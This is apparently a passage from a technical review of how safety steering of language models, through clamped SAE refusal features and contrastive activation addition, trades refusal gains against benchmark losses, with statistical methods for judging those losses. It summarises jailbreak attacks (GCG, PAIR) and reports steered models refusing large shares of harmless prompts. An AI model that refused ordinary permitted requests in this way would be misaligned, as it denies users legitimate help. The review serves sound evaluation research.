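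These margins apply to a single score. If a study reports only the steered and unsteered averages, both have error, so the margin for the difference between them is about 1.4 times as wide, or ±10 points for 171 questions and ±3.4 points for 1,500. The same method gives a margin of about ±3.7 points for SPARE's GSM8K results. Chance could account for the 3.2-point fall in Llama 3.1 8B, but not for the 9.6-point fall in Gemma 2 9B.

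A paired comparison is more precise than comparing two separate averages because both versions of the model answer the same questions and most answers stay the same. When gains and losses are nearly balanced, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(f/n), where n is the number of questions and f is the share whose answers switch between right and wrong. If 6% of 1,500 answers switch, the 95% margin is about ±1.2 points, roughly a third of the margin for separate averages.

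Paired records also show gains and losses that cancel out in the overall score. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found such changes in compressed models and called them "flips". They argue that evaluators should measure flips as well as accuracy, because a compressed model can behave quite differently from the original while its accuracy stays similar. The same reasoning would apply to a steered model.

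Miller also gives a formula for the smallest change that a test is likely to detect. For a paired test that should succeed 80% of the time, it comes to about

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × √(f/n)

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) uses the first five MMLU questions from each subject, 285 in total. If steering changes 6% of the answers, the smallest loss that a test of that size can reliably detect is about 4 points. With 1,500 questions it is 1.8 points, and with all of MMLU it is 0.6.

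Adding questions to a benchmark won't reveal a loss of capability if the model was already guessing. *Deep Noir* (2026) tested models with about 1 billion parameters on 200 MMLU questions. Without steering, they scored 22% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Steering toward spam lowered a Llama model's score by 9.5% and raised an OLMo model's score by 8.5%. *Deep Noir* acknowledges that these changes are noisy, but still calls sentiment steering well contained, partly because it changed scores by no more than 4%. This is weak evidence for the small models because they showed almost no capability that steering could reduce.

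The choice of contrasting examples adds error, as does the choice of questions, because a new set of examples produces a slightly different steering vector, which may have different side effects. Bhandari and Wade ran each condition five times with new examples and new questions, so their intervals include this variation. Published error bars may be too narrow for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis that found that typical evaluation methods underestimate standard errors by 40% to 60%.

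### Why "no significant change" is weak evidence

Researchers usually call a change statistically significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. A result of "no significant change" doesn't prove that steering is safe, because a study is more likely to miss real harm when it asks fewer questions. Suppose accuracy falls by 2 points and 6% of the answers change. With 285 questions, the interval runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8, so the fall is not significant. With all of MMLU, the interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a loss of 1.6, and the same fall is clearly significant.

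An equivalence test requires evidence that any change is small. Before seeing the results, the evaluator sets a capability-loss budget, the largest loss they will accept. With a budget of 3 points, the model passes the usual test if the whole 90% interval lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because the test checks each limit separately, with a 5% chance of error at each. In the example, the model passes on the full MMLU, where the interval runs from −2.3 to −1.7, even though the loss is statistically significant. It fails on the 285-question version because the interval extends to −4.4.

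Bhandari and Wade used a 3-point margin to test whether compressing a model changes how much steering lowers its benchmark score. Across three models, the drop was 1.0 point smaller with 8-bit compression, with an interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 larger. That interval is within the margin, so the result met their rule for equivalence. With 4-bit compression, the interval ran from 6.7 points smaller to 3.3 larger, and they called the result inconclusive. They present both results as descriptive because they had planned to combine 12 sets of experiments. The test compares the drops in compressed and uncompressed models, so passing it doesn't mean that steering itself is harmless.

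None of their single-model comparisons could establish equivalence, as they had expected from their calculations. With 200 questions and 6% of answers changing, the 90% margin for a single steering loss is ±2.8 points, so a model could pass a 3-point test only if its measured loss were almost exactly zero. Comparing one steering loss with another adds more error.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts Kaplan's 2026 method for measuring how running a model more efficiently affects its output quality. Two of Kaplan's controls would also suit steering studies. One compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to see whether the method raises false alarms. The other introduces a known change to see whether the method detects it. Bhandari and Wade's all-position run was a control of this second kind. Without it, they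 could have mistaken the flat MMLU scores for evidence that steering was safe.

### Losses that an average hides

Suppose steering lowers accuracy by 20 points in three of MMLU's 57 subjects and leaves the others unchanged. The average across subjects falls by 3 × 20 / 57, or about 1 point. If the evaluator counts every question equally instead, the fall depends on how many questions those subjects have. Three subjects with about 100 questions each make up only 2% of the test, so the score would fall by about 0.4 points. If the evaluator asks only five questions per subject, a 20-point fall in one subject is one more wrong answer.

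Safety steering could cause uneven losses like these. Questions about computer security or virology mention attacks or dangerous pathogens more often than questions about European history do, so a refusal vector seems more likely to affect them. An evaluator can test for this by naming the subjects of concern beforehand and using more questions on each. Searching all 57 subjects afterwards would produce about three false alarms on average at the usual 5% threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for the number of comparisons.

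Averaging across models can hide losses in the same way. In *Deep Noir*, the spam-steering results for the three small models were −9.5%, +8.5% and −2.5%, which average only about −1.2%.

### What a flat score supports

A flat single-pass MMLU score under last-token steering shows only that the model still ranks the right letter first about as often as before when steering is applied once. An operator who plans to have the model generate text can't rely on that result, and it doesn't justify raising the steering strength.

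A flat score on written solutions is better evidence if the evaluator steers the same tokens as in actual use and counts unreadable answers as wrong. If the 90% interval also stays within the capability-loss budget, the result supports the claim that steering reduces capability on that kind of problem by no more than the budget. The claim applies only to the model and operating point tested, and the evaluator should confirm it on questions not used to choose that operating point. A GSM8K result covers school word problems and doesn't show whether the steered model can still debug a program or follow a long document.

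## How much ability is lost when a refusal feature is amplified?

*Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) reports an early test in which Anthropic steered its model Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 of the millions of features in an SAE. The researchers added each feature's direction to the residual stream at strengths from −20 to 20, then measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Accuracy held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5, a range the researchers called a "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside it.

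Most of the features concerned social bias or politics, but the list in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) includes one for refusal and one for general "safety consciousness". In an example from outside the range, also in the appendix, the researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse while steering it toward awareness of gender bias. At strength 12, it wrote about men in elementary teaching instead.

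Anthropic didn't measure refusals, so we can't determine from this study whether any strength inside the range would have made Claude refuse much more often. The researchers also estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, so the scores were noisy and they could have missed a small loss inside the range. The range of −5 to 5 applies only to that model and SAE.

### Refusal steering in Phi-3 Mini

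O'Brien and colleagues, who first posted their paper in November 2024, measured both the gain in refusals and the loss of ability. They steered Phi-3 Mini after its sixth layer, where their SAE reproduced the activations far more accurately than at the other layers they tried. They needed only one harmful prompt to find candidates for a refusal feature:

1. They asked Phi-3 Mini for instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, and it refused.
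2. They listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal.
3. They amplified each feature in turn on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a test set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them disguised as role-play or hypothetical scenarios.
4. They kept the two features that most increased refusals of the harmful prompts.

A feature can be active during a refusal without causing it. Only nine of the 52 features raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 58% without steering to 60% or more. Feature 22373 had the largest effect, raising refusals of harmful prompts to 97% in this sample, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 6% to 65%. Feature 20528 was more selective, with refusal rates of 84% on harmful prompts and 18% on harmless ones. The researchers used the more aggressive feature, 22373, in their main experiments, so the losses reported there don't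 represent the least aggressive refusal steering available in this model.

The table shows what happened on the full test sets when they clamped feature 22373 at 10 and at 12.

| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased the refusal rate by about 5 points and lowered scores by another 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. Phi-3 Mini kept about three quarters of its margin over guessing on MMLU at 10 and about one quarter at 12. These losses are far too large to be due to chance. The model also had to write its answers, so single-pass scoring didn't make the results look better than they were.

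Steering also made the model refuse many harmless requests. At a clamp of 12, it refused 68.4% of the harmless WildGuard prompts, up from 6.0%. Many of these prompts imitate the style of an attack (one asks the model to play a marine biologist working for Greenpeace), so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. On XSTest, refusals of harmless questions rose from 21.6% to 45.6%, while refusals of harmful ones rose only from 90.5% to 94.0%. Phi-3 Mini already refused most plainly worded harmful questions, so steering could add few refusals there.

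### How strong does the steering need to be?

The clamp strength an operator needs depends on the attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters to a harmful prompt to try to make the model begin its answer with "Sure". GCG succeeded against the unsteered Phi-3 Mini 53.8% of the time. Clamping both refusal features at 4 cut that to 13.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell by 3.0 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2.0. At a clamp of 6, GCG succeeded 3.3% of the time and the MMLU loss was 7.1 points.

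Attacks written in ordinary language were harder to stop. One such attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep rewriting a harmful request until the target model complies. It succeeded in 91% of attempts without steering. Clamping feature 22373 at 8, 10 and 12 lowered the success rate to 70%, 41% and 10% respectively. Reducing it to 10% therefore required the clamp value of 12, at which MMLU accuracy was 36%.

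Clamping both features at a high strength of 12 raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts to 98.8%, less than 3 points higher than with feature 22373 alone. But the model also refused 90.3% of the harmless prompts, scored near chance on MMLU, and solved only 8.3% of the GSM8K problems.

### Could the autoencoder itself have caused the loss?

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the SAE alone damages Phi-3 Mini by running the model with the reconstructed activations and no steering. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, but TruthfulQA rose by 1.3 points and GSM8K by 3.2.

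Even the small MMLU loss probably did not contribute to the steering results. The steering method adds back whatever the SAE fails to reproduce, so an unclamped SAE leaves the activations unchanged. Nearly all the damage must therefore come from the clamping.

### A system prompt and attention steering

O'Brien and colleagues compared feature steering with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The prompt told Phi-3 Mini to act as a responsible AI, avoid harmful or misleading content, and refuse further interactions with users who kept insisting. The model refused 58.3% of harmful WildGuard prompts with neither intervention, 69.5% with the system prompt, and 90.7% with the refusal feature clamped at 10. The system prompt had little effect on benchmark scores. On average, it was about as effective as feature steering against attacks that build up to a harmful request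 over as many as ten turns.

The researchers also tried PASTA, which makes chosen attention heads give more weight to a highlighted passage, here the system prompt. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens. With 64 heads chosen for their effect on toxic prompts, the model refused 91.6% of harmful WildGuard prompts. Steering more heads generally raised refusals and lowered benchmark scores, much as amplifying the refusal feature did.

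One version of PASTA steered attention heads chosen because they had little effect on a separate multiple-choice test. Benchmark scores barely changed because the steering had almost no effect. The model refused only 70.8% of harmful prompts, about the same as with the system prompt alone.

No method beat the unsteered model on every measure, and all of them increased refusals of harmless prompts.

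### What went wrong on the benchmarks?

The steered Phi-3 Mini scored lower because it answered questions incorrectly, not because it refused them. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in its benchmark answers and found none. One problem asks how many units are empty in a building with 15 floors and eight units on each floor, if three quarters of the units are occupied. The answer is 30. The steered model gave 270, although the building has only 120 units.

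Nor was the damage confined to sensitive subjects. Accuracy fell in all 57 MMLU subjects, and the table shows a selection.

| Subject | Unsteered | Steered | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school world history | 81.4% | 27.0% | 54.4 |
| Marketing | 89.3% | 41.0% | 48.3 |
| Professional medicine | 73.5% | 26.1% | 47.4 |
| Computer security | 78.0% | 43.0% | 35.0 |
| Virology | 50.0% | 35.5% | 14.5 |
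| College mathematics | 35.0% | 30.0% | 5.0 |

Accuracy fell more in marketing than in computer security, and virology was among the subjects where it fell least. Some of the smallest drops were in subjects where the model had not scored far above guessing to begin with. In college mathematics it started only 10 points above guessing, and a 5-point fall on 100 questions could be due to chance.

Question length may be another reason for the losses in history, medicine and law. Scores in the three high school history subjects, professional medicine and professional law all fell to between 24.9% and 27.0%, roughly the level of guessing. Many questions in these subjects include a long passage or case description, so the clamp disturbs more tokens. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and scores in some subjects with short questions, such as econometrics, fell just as low.

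Part of the MMLU loss came from the steered model's bias toward the letter C. The correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters, so the fall from 68.8% to 36.0% may overstate how much knowledge became unavailable. The letter bias can't explain the loss on GSM8K, though, because those problems aren't multiple choice.

The researchers also tried multiplying the refusal feature's value instead of fixing it. Multiplying by 100 lowered MMLU accuracy by only about a point, but multiplying by 500 lowered it to 1.8%. Since multiplying zero has no effect, the SAE must give the feature at least a small value on ordinary exam questions. A score of 1.8% is also far below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that most of the answers were unreadable.

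### The philosophy control

Making a model safer might itself cause these losses, since a more cautious model might also be less willing to commit to an answer. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the loss was specific to safety by amplifying another of the 52 features, one for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety.

The steered model brought philosophy into unrelated conversations. When asked how to cancel an unwanted mobile phone subscription, it discussed Immanuel Kant's idea of a self beyond the world of appearances. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, its output named the computer scientist Alan Turing as their creator. It still correctly gave New York as the location of the United Nations headquarters.

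Amplifying philosophy could reduce benchmark accuracy even more than amplifying refusal did. That loss is hard to explain as a result of making the model safer, because amplifying philosophy lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 58% to 34% in the 250-prompt sample. The comparison is also reasonably fair, because the researchers trained their SAE so that every feature's direction has the same length. A given clamp value therefore moves the residual stream about equally far for either feature when both start near zero.

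The sample also casts doubt on the refusal counts. With the philosophy feature amplified, the apparent refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 6% to 30%. Phi-3 Mini may have refused more of them, or the classifier may have counted rambling answers as refusals. If the classifier made that mistake, some of the over-refusal recorded under heavy refusal steering could also be failed answers rather than refusals.

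A single philosophy feature is a limited control, but Anthropic's results support the same conclusion. Anthropic tested 29 features, on subjects as different as empathy, political neutrality and Asian food, and all of them reduced MMLU accuracy when steered outside about the same range of strengths. In both studies, steering strength seems to matter more than whether the concept relates to safety.

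*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared steering refusal features with steering random ones in small Qwen3.5 models that had no chat training. It used harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as laundering money through a film's crowdfunding campaign. With O'Brien and colleagues' method of steering a refusal feature, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 48.0%, compared with 50.0% for random features. Accuracy on GPQA was 40.0% for both. But refusal steering produced a safe refusal only 2.3% of the time, and 19.0% of the outputs collapsed into unusable text. The small difference on MMLU-Pro is therefore weak evidence of how much ability a model would lose if refusal steering were effective.

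### Does Llama 3.1 8B lose as much?

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, again with an SAE at layer 6. They tested a wider range of strengths than in their main Phi-3 results, which shows where the losses begin. The table gives results for the better of their two refusal features, number 28305. The clamp values aren't comparable with those for Phi-3 Mini.

| Clamp | Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | Harmless XSTest questions refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
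|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 8.0% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 0.5 | 63.9% | 3.9% | 8.4% | 67.6% | 83.3% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 5.6% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.0 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 8.0% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 9.6% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4.0 | 84.5% | 25.0% | 15.2% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

The paper gives two over-refusal rates for harmless XSTest questions at a clamp of 2.5, 60.65% in its summary table and 8.00% in the fuller appendix table. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because it lies between the values for the neighbouring strengths (6.8% and 9.6%), and 60.65% also appears as the GSM8K score in the same row of the summary table. Refusal steering at this strength didn't increase over-refusal on XSTest, although it did on WildGuard.

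Mild steering did little harm to capability. At a clamp of 1.5, Llama's refusal rate on harmful prompts rose by 13 points, while its MMLU score fell by 2.4 points and its GSM8K score rose by 2.6. An operator willing to lose up to 3 points on each benchmark could have steered that far, though they would need to confirm the result on new questions. Raising the clamp from 2.0 to 3.0 added less than 6 points to the refusal rate but reduced GSM8K accuracy from 76.6% to 7.1%.

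MMLU was a poor indicator of that collapse. At a clamp of 3.0, Llama could hardly solve a school word problem but still scored 53.1% on MMLU, more than twice what guessing would give.

The loss also depended heavily on which refusal feature was amplified. The other refusal feature in Llama, number 22992, needed a clamp of 3.0 to reach about the same refusal rate (81%) as feature 28305 at 2.5 (80%). At those settings, MMLU accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer either feature (57.6% with 22992 and 59.1% with 28305), but GSM8K accuracy was 6.8% with 22992 and 60.7% with 28305.

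Clamping feature 22992 at still higher strengths pushed Llama's scores far below those of random guessing. It scored 0.2% on TruthfulQA at a clamp of 4.0, although the test asked only for "True" or "False", and 3.7% on MMLU at 6.0. The model had almost certainly stopped answering in a form that the scoring program could read.

Newer work on other models and SAEs has found a similar pattern. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that conventional SAE steering improved Qwen and Gemma models' results on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, but lowered their MMLU accuracy. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compared several SAE methods and found that strong clamping degraded the output with every one. Its own method degraded the output least, but doubling the strength from 10 to 20 raised perplexity from about 1.4 times the unsteered level to 2.3 times. At strength 20, steering left the model's most probable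 next token unchanged in fewer than 62% of cases.

### Auto Steer on Llama 8B and 70B

In the experiments on Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers prepared their own SAEs and features. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) instead tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour in plain English, such as "be funny". Auto Steer then generates examples that do and don't show the behaviour, finds the SAE features that distinguish them, and returns a set of features with a value for each.

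Sprejer and colleagues used Auto Steer on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with descriptions of 14 behaviours. The models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and had to write out their reasoning before choosing a letter. The researchers compared Auto Steer with a plain prompt that asked for the behaviour, with both together, and with no attempt to change the behaviour. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how strongly it showed the behaviour and how coherent it was.

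| Model and method | MMLU accuracy | Behaviour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no change | 64.1% | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 66.2% | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 46.3% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 8B, both | 52.9% | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Llama 70B, no change | 85.5% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 86.9% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Llama 70B, both | 79.0% | 3.3 | 4.4 |

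Auto Steer scored about 20 points lower than the prompt on the smaller model and 13.5 points lower on the larger one. The larger model may be more robust, but Sprejer and colleagues point out that the default steering strength might have been milder for it.

Accuracy varied widely around the averages, depending on the behaviour. On the 8B model, accuracy with Auto Steer was 61.4% for persuasive answers and 60.8% for both concise and diplomatic ones, close to the unsteered 64.1%. It was 33.3% for emotional answers, 32.2% for humorous ones and 24.7% for educational ones. On the 70B model, steering toward motivational answers reduced accuracy to 36.3%. Many of the largest losses came from behaviours that exam answers don't normally show. Exam answers are often diplomatic or technical already, so steering toward those tones required less change.

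Less coherent answers were less accurate. Answers rated near 1 for coherence were right 30% to 35% of the time, while those rated 5 were right 70% to 90% of the time. Harder questions could produce both confused reasoning and wrong answers, so the incoherence may not have caused the errors.

Sprejer and colleagues attribute the damage to the steering mechanism, since prompts that asked for the same behaviours did no harm. But the prompts also changed behaviour much less. On the 70B model, prompting raised the average behaviour score by 0.02 points, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer. A fairer test would compare accuracy at equal behaviour scores, but the researchers used Auto Steer only at its default strength. When O'Brien and colleagues steered Llama, a moderate reduction in strength turned a severe loss into a small one, so Auto Steer might also do much less harm at a lower strength.

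Because there are few questions, each behaviour's accuracy has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so the 2.7-point loss for persuasive answers could be chance. The losses for humorous and emotional answers are much too large to be chance. The overall averages are more reliable because each combines 14 behaviours, although every behaviour was tested on the same questions.

The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so part of the measured loss may be a failure to follow the answer format. The tag was missing mostly when the text was incoherent.

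Only four of the 14 behaviours were relevant to safety: being persuasive, emotional, authoritative or misleading. None was refusal or honesty, and a developer concerned with safety would normally want to make a model less misleading, not more. The 20-point loss is good evidence that Auto Steer at its default setting can damage a model's reasoning, but much weaker evidence of how much ability a model loses when it is steered to refuse harmful requests, which O'Brien and colleagues measured directly.

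## How much ability is lost with vectors built from contrasting examples?

Papers on contrastive activation addition (CAA) usually report much smaller losses than O'Brien and colleagues found when they clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. At ordinary strengths, CAA often changes MMLU scores by less than three points, while clamping lowered them by 10 to 33. But CAA usually changes the target behavior less too, and most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. When Raj gave steered models school word problems, accuracy fell by about 10 points on average, at settings chosen to keep losses on other benchmarks within three points.

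### The original CAA result

Panickssery and colleagues tested their seven CAA vectors on Llama 2 13B Chat with 570 MMLU questions, each reduced to two options. The unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With steering at multipliers of +1 and −1, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, and the researchers concluded that steering did not significantly affect MMLU performance.

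The table shows results for the direction a safety team would normally want. The researchers measured the target effect at layer 13 and MMLU at layer 14, so the two columns don't describe exactly the same setting.

| Steering | Average probability of the behaviour, before and after | MMLU, average probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.63 |
| More refusal | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.59 |
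| More corrigibility | 0.57 to 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Less hallucination | 0.54 to 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.63 to 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Less survival instinct | 0.35 to 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Less preference for immediate reward | 0.49 to 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Less coordination with other AIs | 0.22 to 0.20 | 0.61 |

These losses are small in absolute terms, but the unsteered model was only 0.13 above guessing. Steering toward refusal removed about a third of that margin, and steering against hallucination removed nearly half. The average over the seven rows is 0.60, compared with 0.63 without steering. Steering the same behaviours in the opposite direction also gave an average of 0.63.

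The evidence doesn't establish that safety itself caused the losses, because six of the seven behaviours also fit another pattern, in which subtracting a vector causes a larger loss than adding it. Refusal is the only exception. The average probability assigned to the right answer can also fall when the model becomes less confident but still prefers that answer, so we can't tell from the original result how many more questions the steered model would get wrong.

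The evidence on refusal in written answers is mixed. Panickssery and colleagues report that, for all seven behaviours, adding the vector raised GPT-4's rating of how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, and subtracting it lowered the rating. But in their comparison with fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B Chat's average refusal rating was 4.62, on a scale up to 10, both without steering and with a multiplier of +1. In the same comparison, steering against sycophancy had a clearer effect, lowering the rating from 0.58 to 0.26. Larger multipliers would have had a stronger effect but, as noted earlier, they made the text worse.

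### Setting a budget for lost ability

Raj measured how much an operator can change a target behaviour without exceeding a fixed limit on capability loss. The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with the seven behaviours from the original CAA paper. Raj steered each behaviour both up and down, which gave 14 cases per model and 56 in total.

The procedure for each case was as follows.

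1. Build a steering vector at every layer. Refusal had 275 pairs of contrasting answers for this step, sycophancy had 900 and corrigibility had 204.
2. Choose the layer by target effect alone, using a separate set of behaviour questions. Raj tried every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then tried nine neighbouring layers at strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5.
3. At the chosen layer, measure the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag at each strength, with about 1,400 to 1,500 questions from each.
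4. Rule out every strength that might exceed the budget, and choose the remaining one with the largest target effect. If no useful strength remains, leave the model unsteered.
5. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them on new behaviour questions and new benchmark questions. If they fail, don't choose again.

The rule in step 4 uses the lower end of the 95% interval, which is the largest loss that the data make reasonably plausible. Let L_k(α) be that lower end for the change in accuracy on benchmark k at strength α. A strength is allowed if

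C(α) = min [ L_MMLU(α), L_ARC(α), L_HellaSwag(α) ] ≥ −ε

where ε is the budget. Raj used budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Because the rule takes the minimum, a gain on one benchmark can't make up for a loss on another.

The following example uses invented numbers. An operator wants more refusals and measures four strengths. All figures are in percentage points.

| Strength | Increase in refusal | Lower end for MMLU | Lower end for ARC-Challenge | Lower end for HellaSwag | C(α) |
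|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| 1.0 | 8 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| 1.5 | 11 | −2.0 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| 2.0 | 13 | −3.1 | −3.0 | −5.2 | −5.2 |

With a 1-point budget, even the weakest steering is too risky. A 3-point budget allows a strength of 1.0, and a 5-point budget allows 1.5. If the operator had checked only MMLU, they would have accepted 1.5 with the 3-point budget too and missed the possible loss on HellaSwag.

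The operator now fixes the steering strength at 1.0 and tests the model on new questions. Suppose HellaSwag accuracy falls by 1.9 points, with a margin of error of 1.3. The loss could plausibly be as large as 3.2 points, so the setting fails the 3-point limit even though the measured loss is within it.

### How many settings passed?

The table gives the results for the four real models. A setting passed if, on new questions, the target effect was clearly above zero and all three benchmarks stayed within the budget.

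| Budget | Cases with any steering | Passed both tests | Share of steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

With the 1-point budget, the target effect held up in 23 of the 24 steered cases, but only nine stayed within the budget. With the 3-point budget, the target effect held up in 48 of 55 cases and the benchmarks held up in 44. Raising the budget from 3 to 5 points added only three successful cases.

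The results at 1 point are hard to interpret because testing a 1-point budget takes far more questions than these benchmarks have. Suppose steering changes 2% of the answers, half for better and half for worse, so that it does no harm on average. By the earlier formula for paired comparisons, it would still pass all three held-out benchmarks only about 40% of the time, close to the 37.5% observed. Raj also warns that the low pass rate may partly reflect cautious error margins.

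Chance is a weaker explanation for the failures at the 3-point budget. Under the same assumptions, a harmless setting would almost always pass, so most of the 11 settings that went over budget probably caused a real loss. The procedure selects the strongest steering that appears to fit the budget, so many of the chosen settings will lie near the limit, where a slightly worse result on new questions is enough to fail.

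The models also differed, with Qwen2.5 passing in 12 of 14 cases under the 3-point budget and Mistral in 8. Qwen2.5 may have kept its abilities more often partly because steering had less effect on it. Over all the steered settings in the study, CAA changed the probability of the target answer by 8 points in Qwen2.5 and 16 in Mistral.

MMLU was often the benchmark closest to the limit in Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag was often the closest in the other three models. An evaluator who applied the limit only to MMLU could therefore have accepted steering that was too strong for HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning.

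Raj chose the layer before testing capability and did not search over layer and strength together, so the losses may be somewhat larger than necessary. Another layer might have given almost the same target effect with less loss of capability.

### What happened on benchmarks outside the budget?

Raj next took the settings chosen under the 3-point budget and tested them on two datasets that had not been used to choose them, GSM8K and WikiText-2. GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points. WikiText-2 perplexity rose by an average of 6.63%, enough to raise a perplexity of 10 to about 10.7.

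The average GSM8K loss is more than three times the budget, and it probably wasn't confined to settings that had failed the held-out test. The average covers 56 cases, of which 11 had failed that test by going over budget on new questions and one was unsteered. If the other 44 had lost nothing, those 11 would have had to lose an average of 52 points each, which would require a collapse in every one. Keeping MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag within three points therefore didn't guarantee that the models could still solve word problems.

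The loss in any one case is much less certain, because the test had only 64 questions. Raj gave each model eight worked examples and had it write out its solutions. In 14 of the 56 cases, the interval excluded zero and supported a loss. The other 42 cases don't show that mathematical ability was preserved. If 20% of the answers changed, the margin of error for one case would be about ±11 points, so even an average-sized loss could be missed. The overall average is more reliable, but less reliable than it would be if each case had used different questions instead of the same 64.

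The table gives the published rank correlation between relative steering strength and lost ability for each model. A correlation of 1 would mean that stronger steering always did more damage, and 0 would mean there was no relationship.

| Model | GSM8K loss and strength | WikiText-2 loss and strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.72 |
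| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| All four | 0.57 | 0.82 |

Stronger steering did more damage in every model. The relationship is weaker for GSM8K, probably partly because there were few questions. In Llama 3.1, the ordinary correlation between GSM8K loss and strength was 0.82, much higher than the rank correlation of 0.49. That could happen if the loss was far larger at a few of the strongest settings than at the rest, though 14 cases are too few to be sure.

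Steering may also have reduced GSM8K scores by different amounts for refusal, sycophancy and the other behaviours. Raj doesn't give the loss for each behaviour, so the 10-point average can't be used to estimate the loss from steering toward refusal. Half of the cases also steered against the usual safety goal, for example toward sycophancy or hallucination.

CAA vectors seem to shift the target behaviour as well as disrupt the model, at least on two-option questions. Raj used a stricter control than the equal-length random vectors mentioned earlier, scaling random vectors until they changed next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the CAA vectors did. These random vectors hardly moved the target behaviour, while the CAA vectors raised it by 12 points on average.

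### Does the target effect carry over to written answers?

The behaviour questions used to choose the settings had two answer options each. If the steering doesn't also work in ordinary writing, an operator loses ability for no benefit. Raj therefore gave the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, again using the settings chosen under the 3-point budget. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, and was not told which answers came from a steered model.

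| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering against sycophancy clearly worked. Steering toward refusal did not increase refusal, and steering against hallucination gave a slightly higher hallucination score than no steering. A single judge model produced the ratings, and nobody checked them against human ones. The refusal result is still consistent with that of Llama 2 7B Chat, whose refusal rating did not change at a multiplier of +1.

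Steering against hallucination did better on TruthfulQA, where the models chose between two statements. It raised the scores of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral by 4 to 9 points, but not Qwen2.5's. Success on two-option questions therefore poorly predicted whether steering would reduce invented facts in a written answer.

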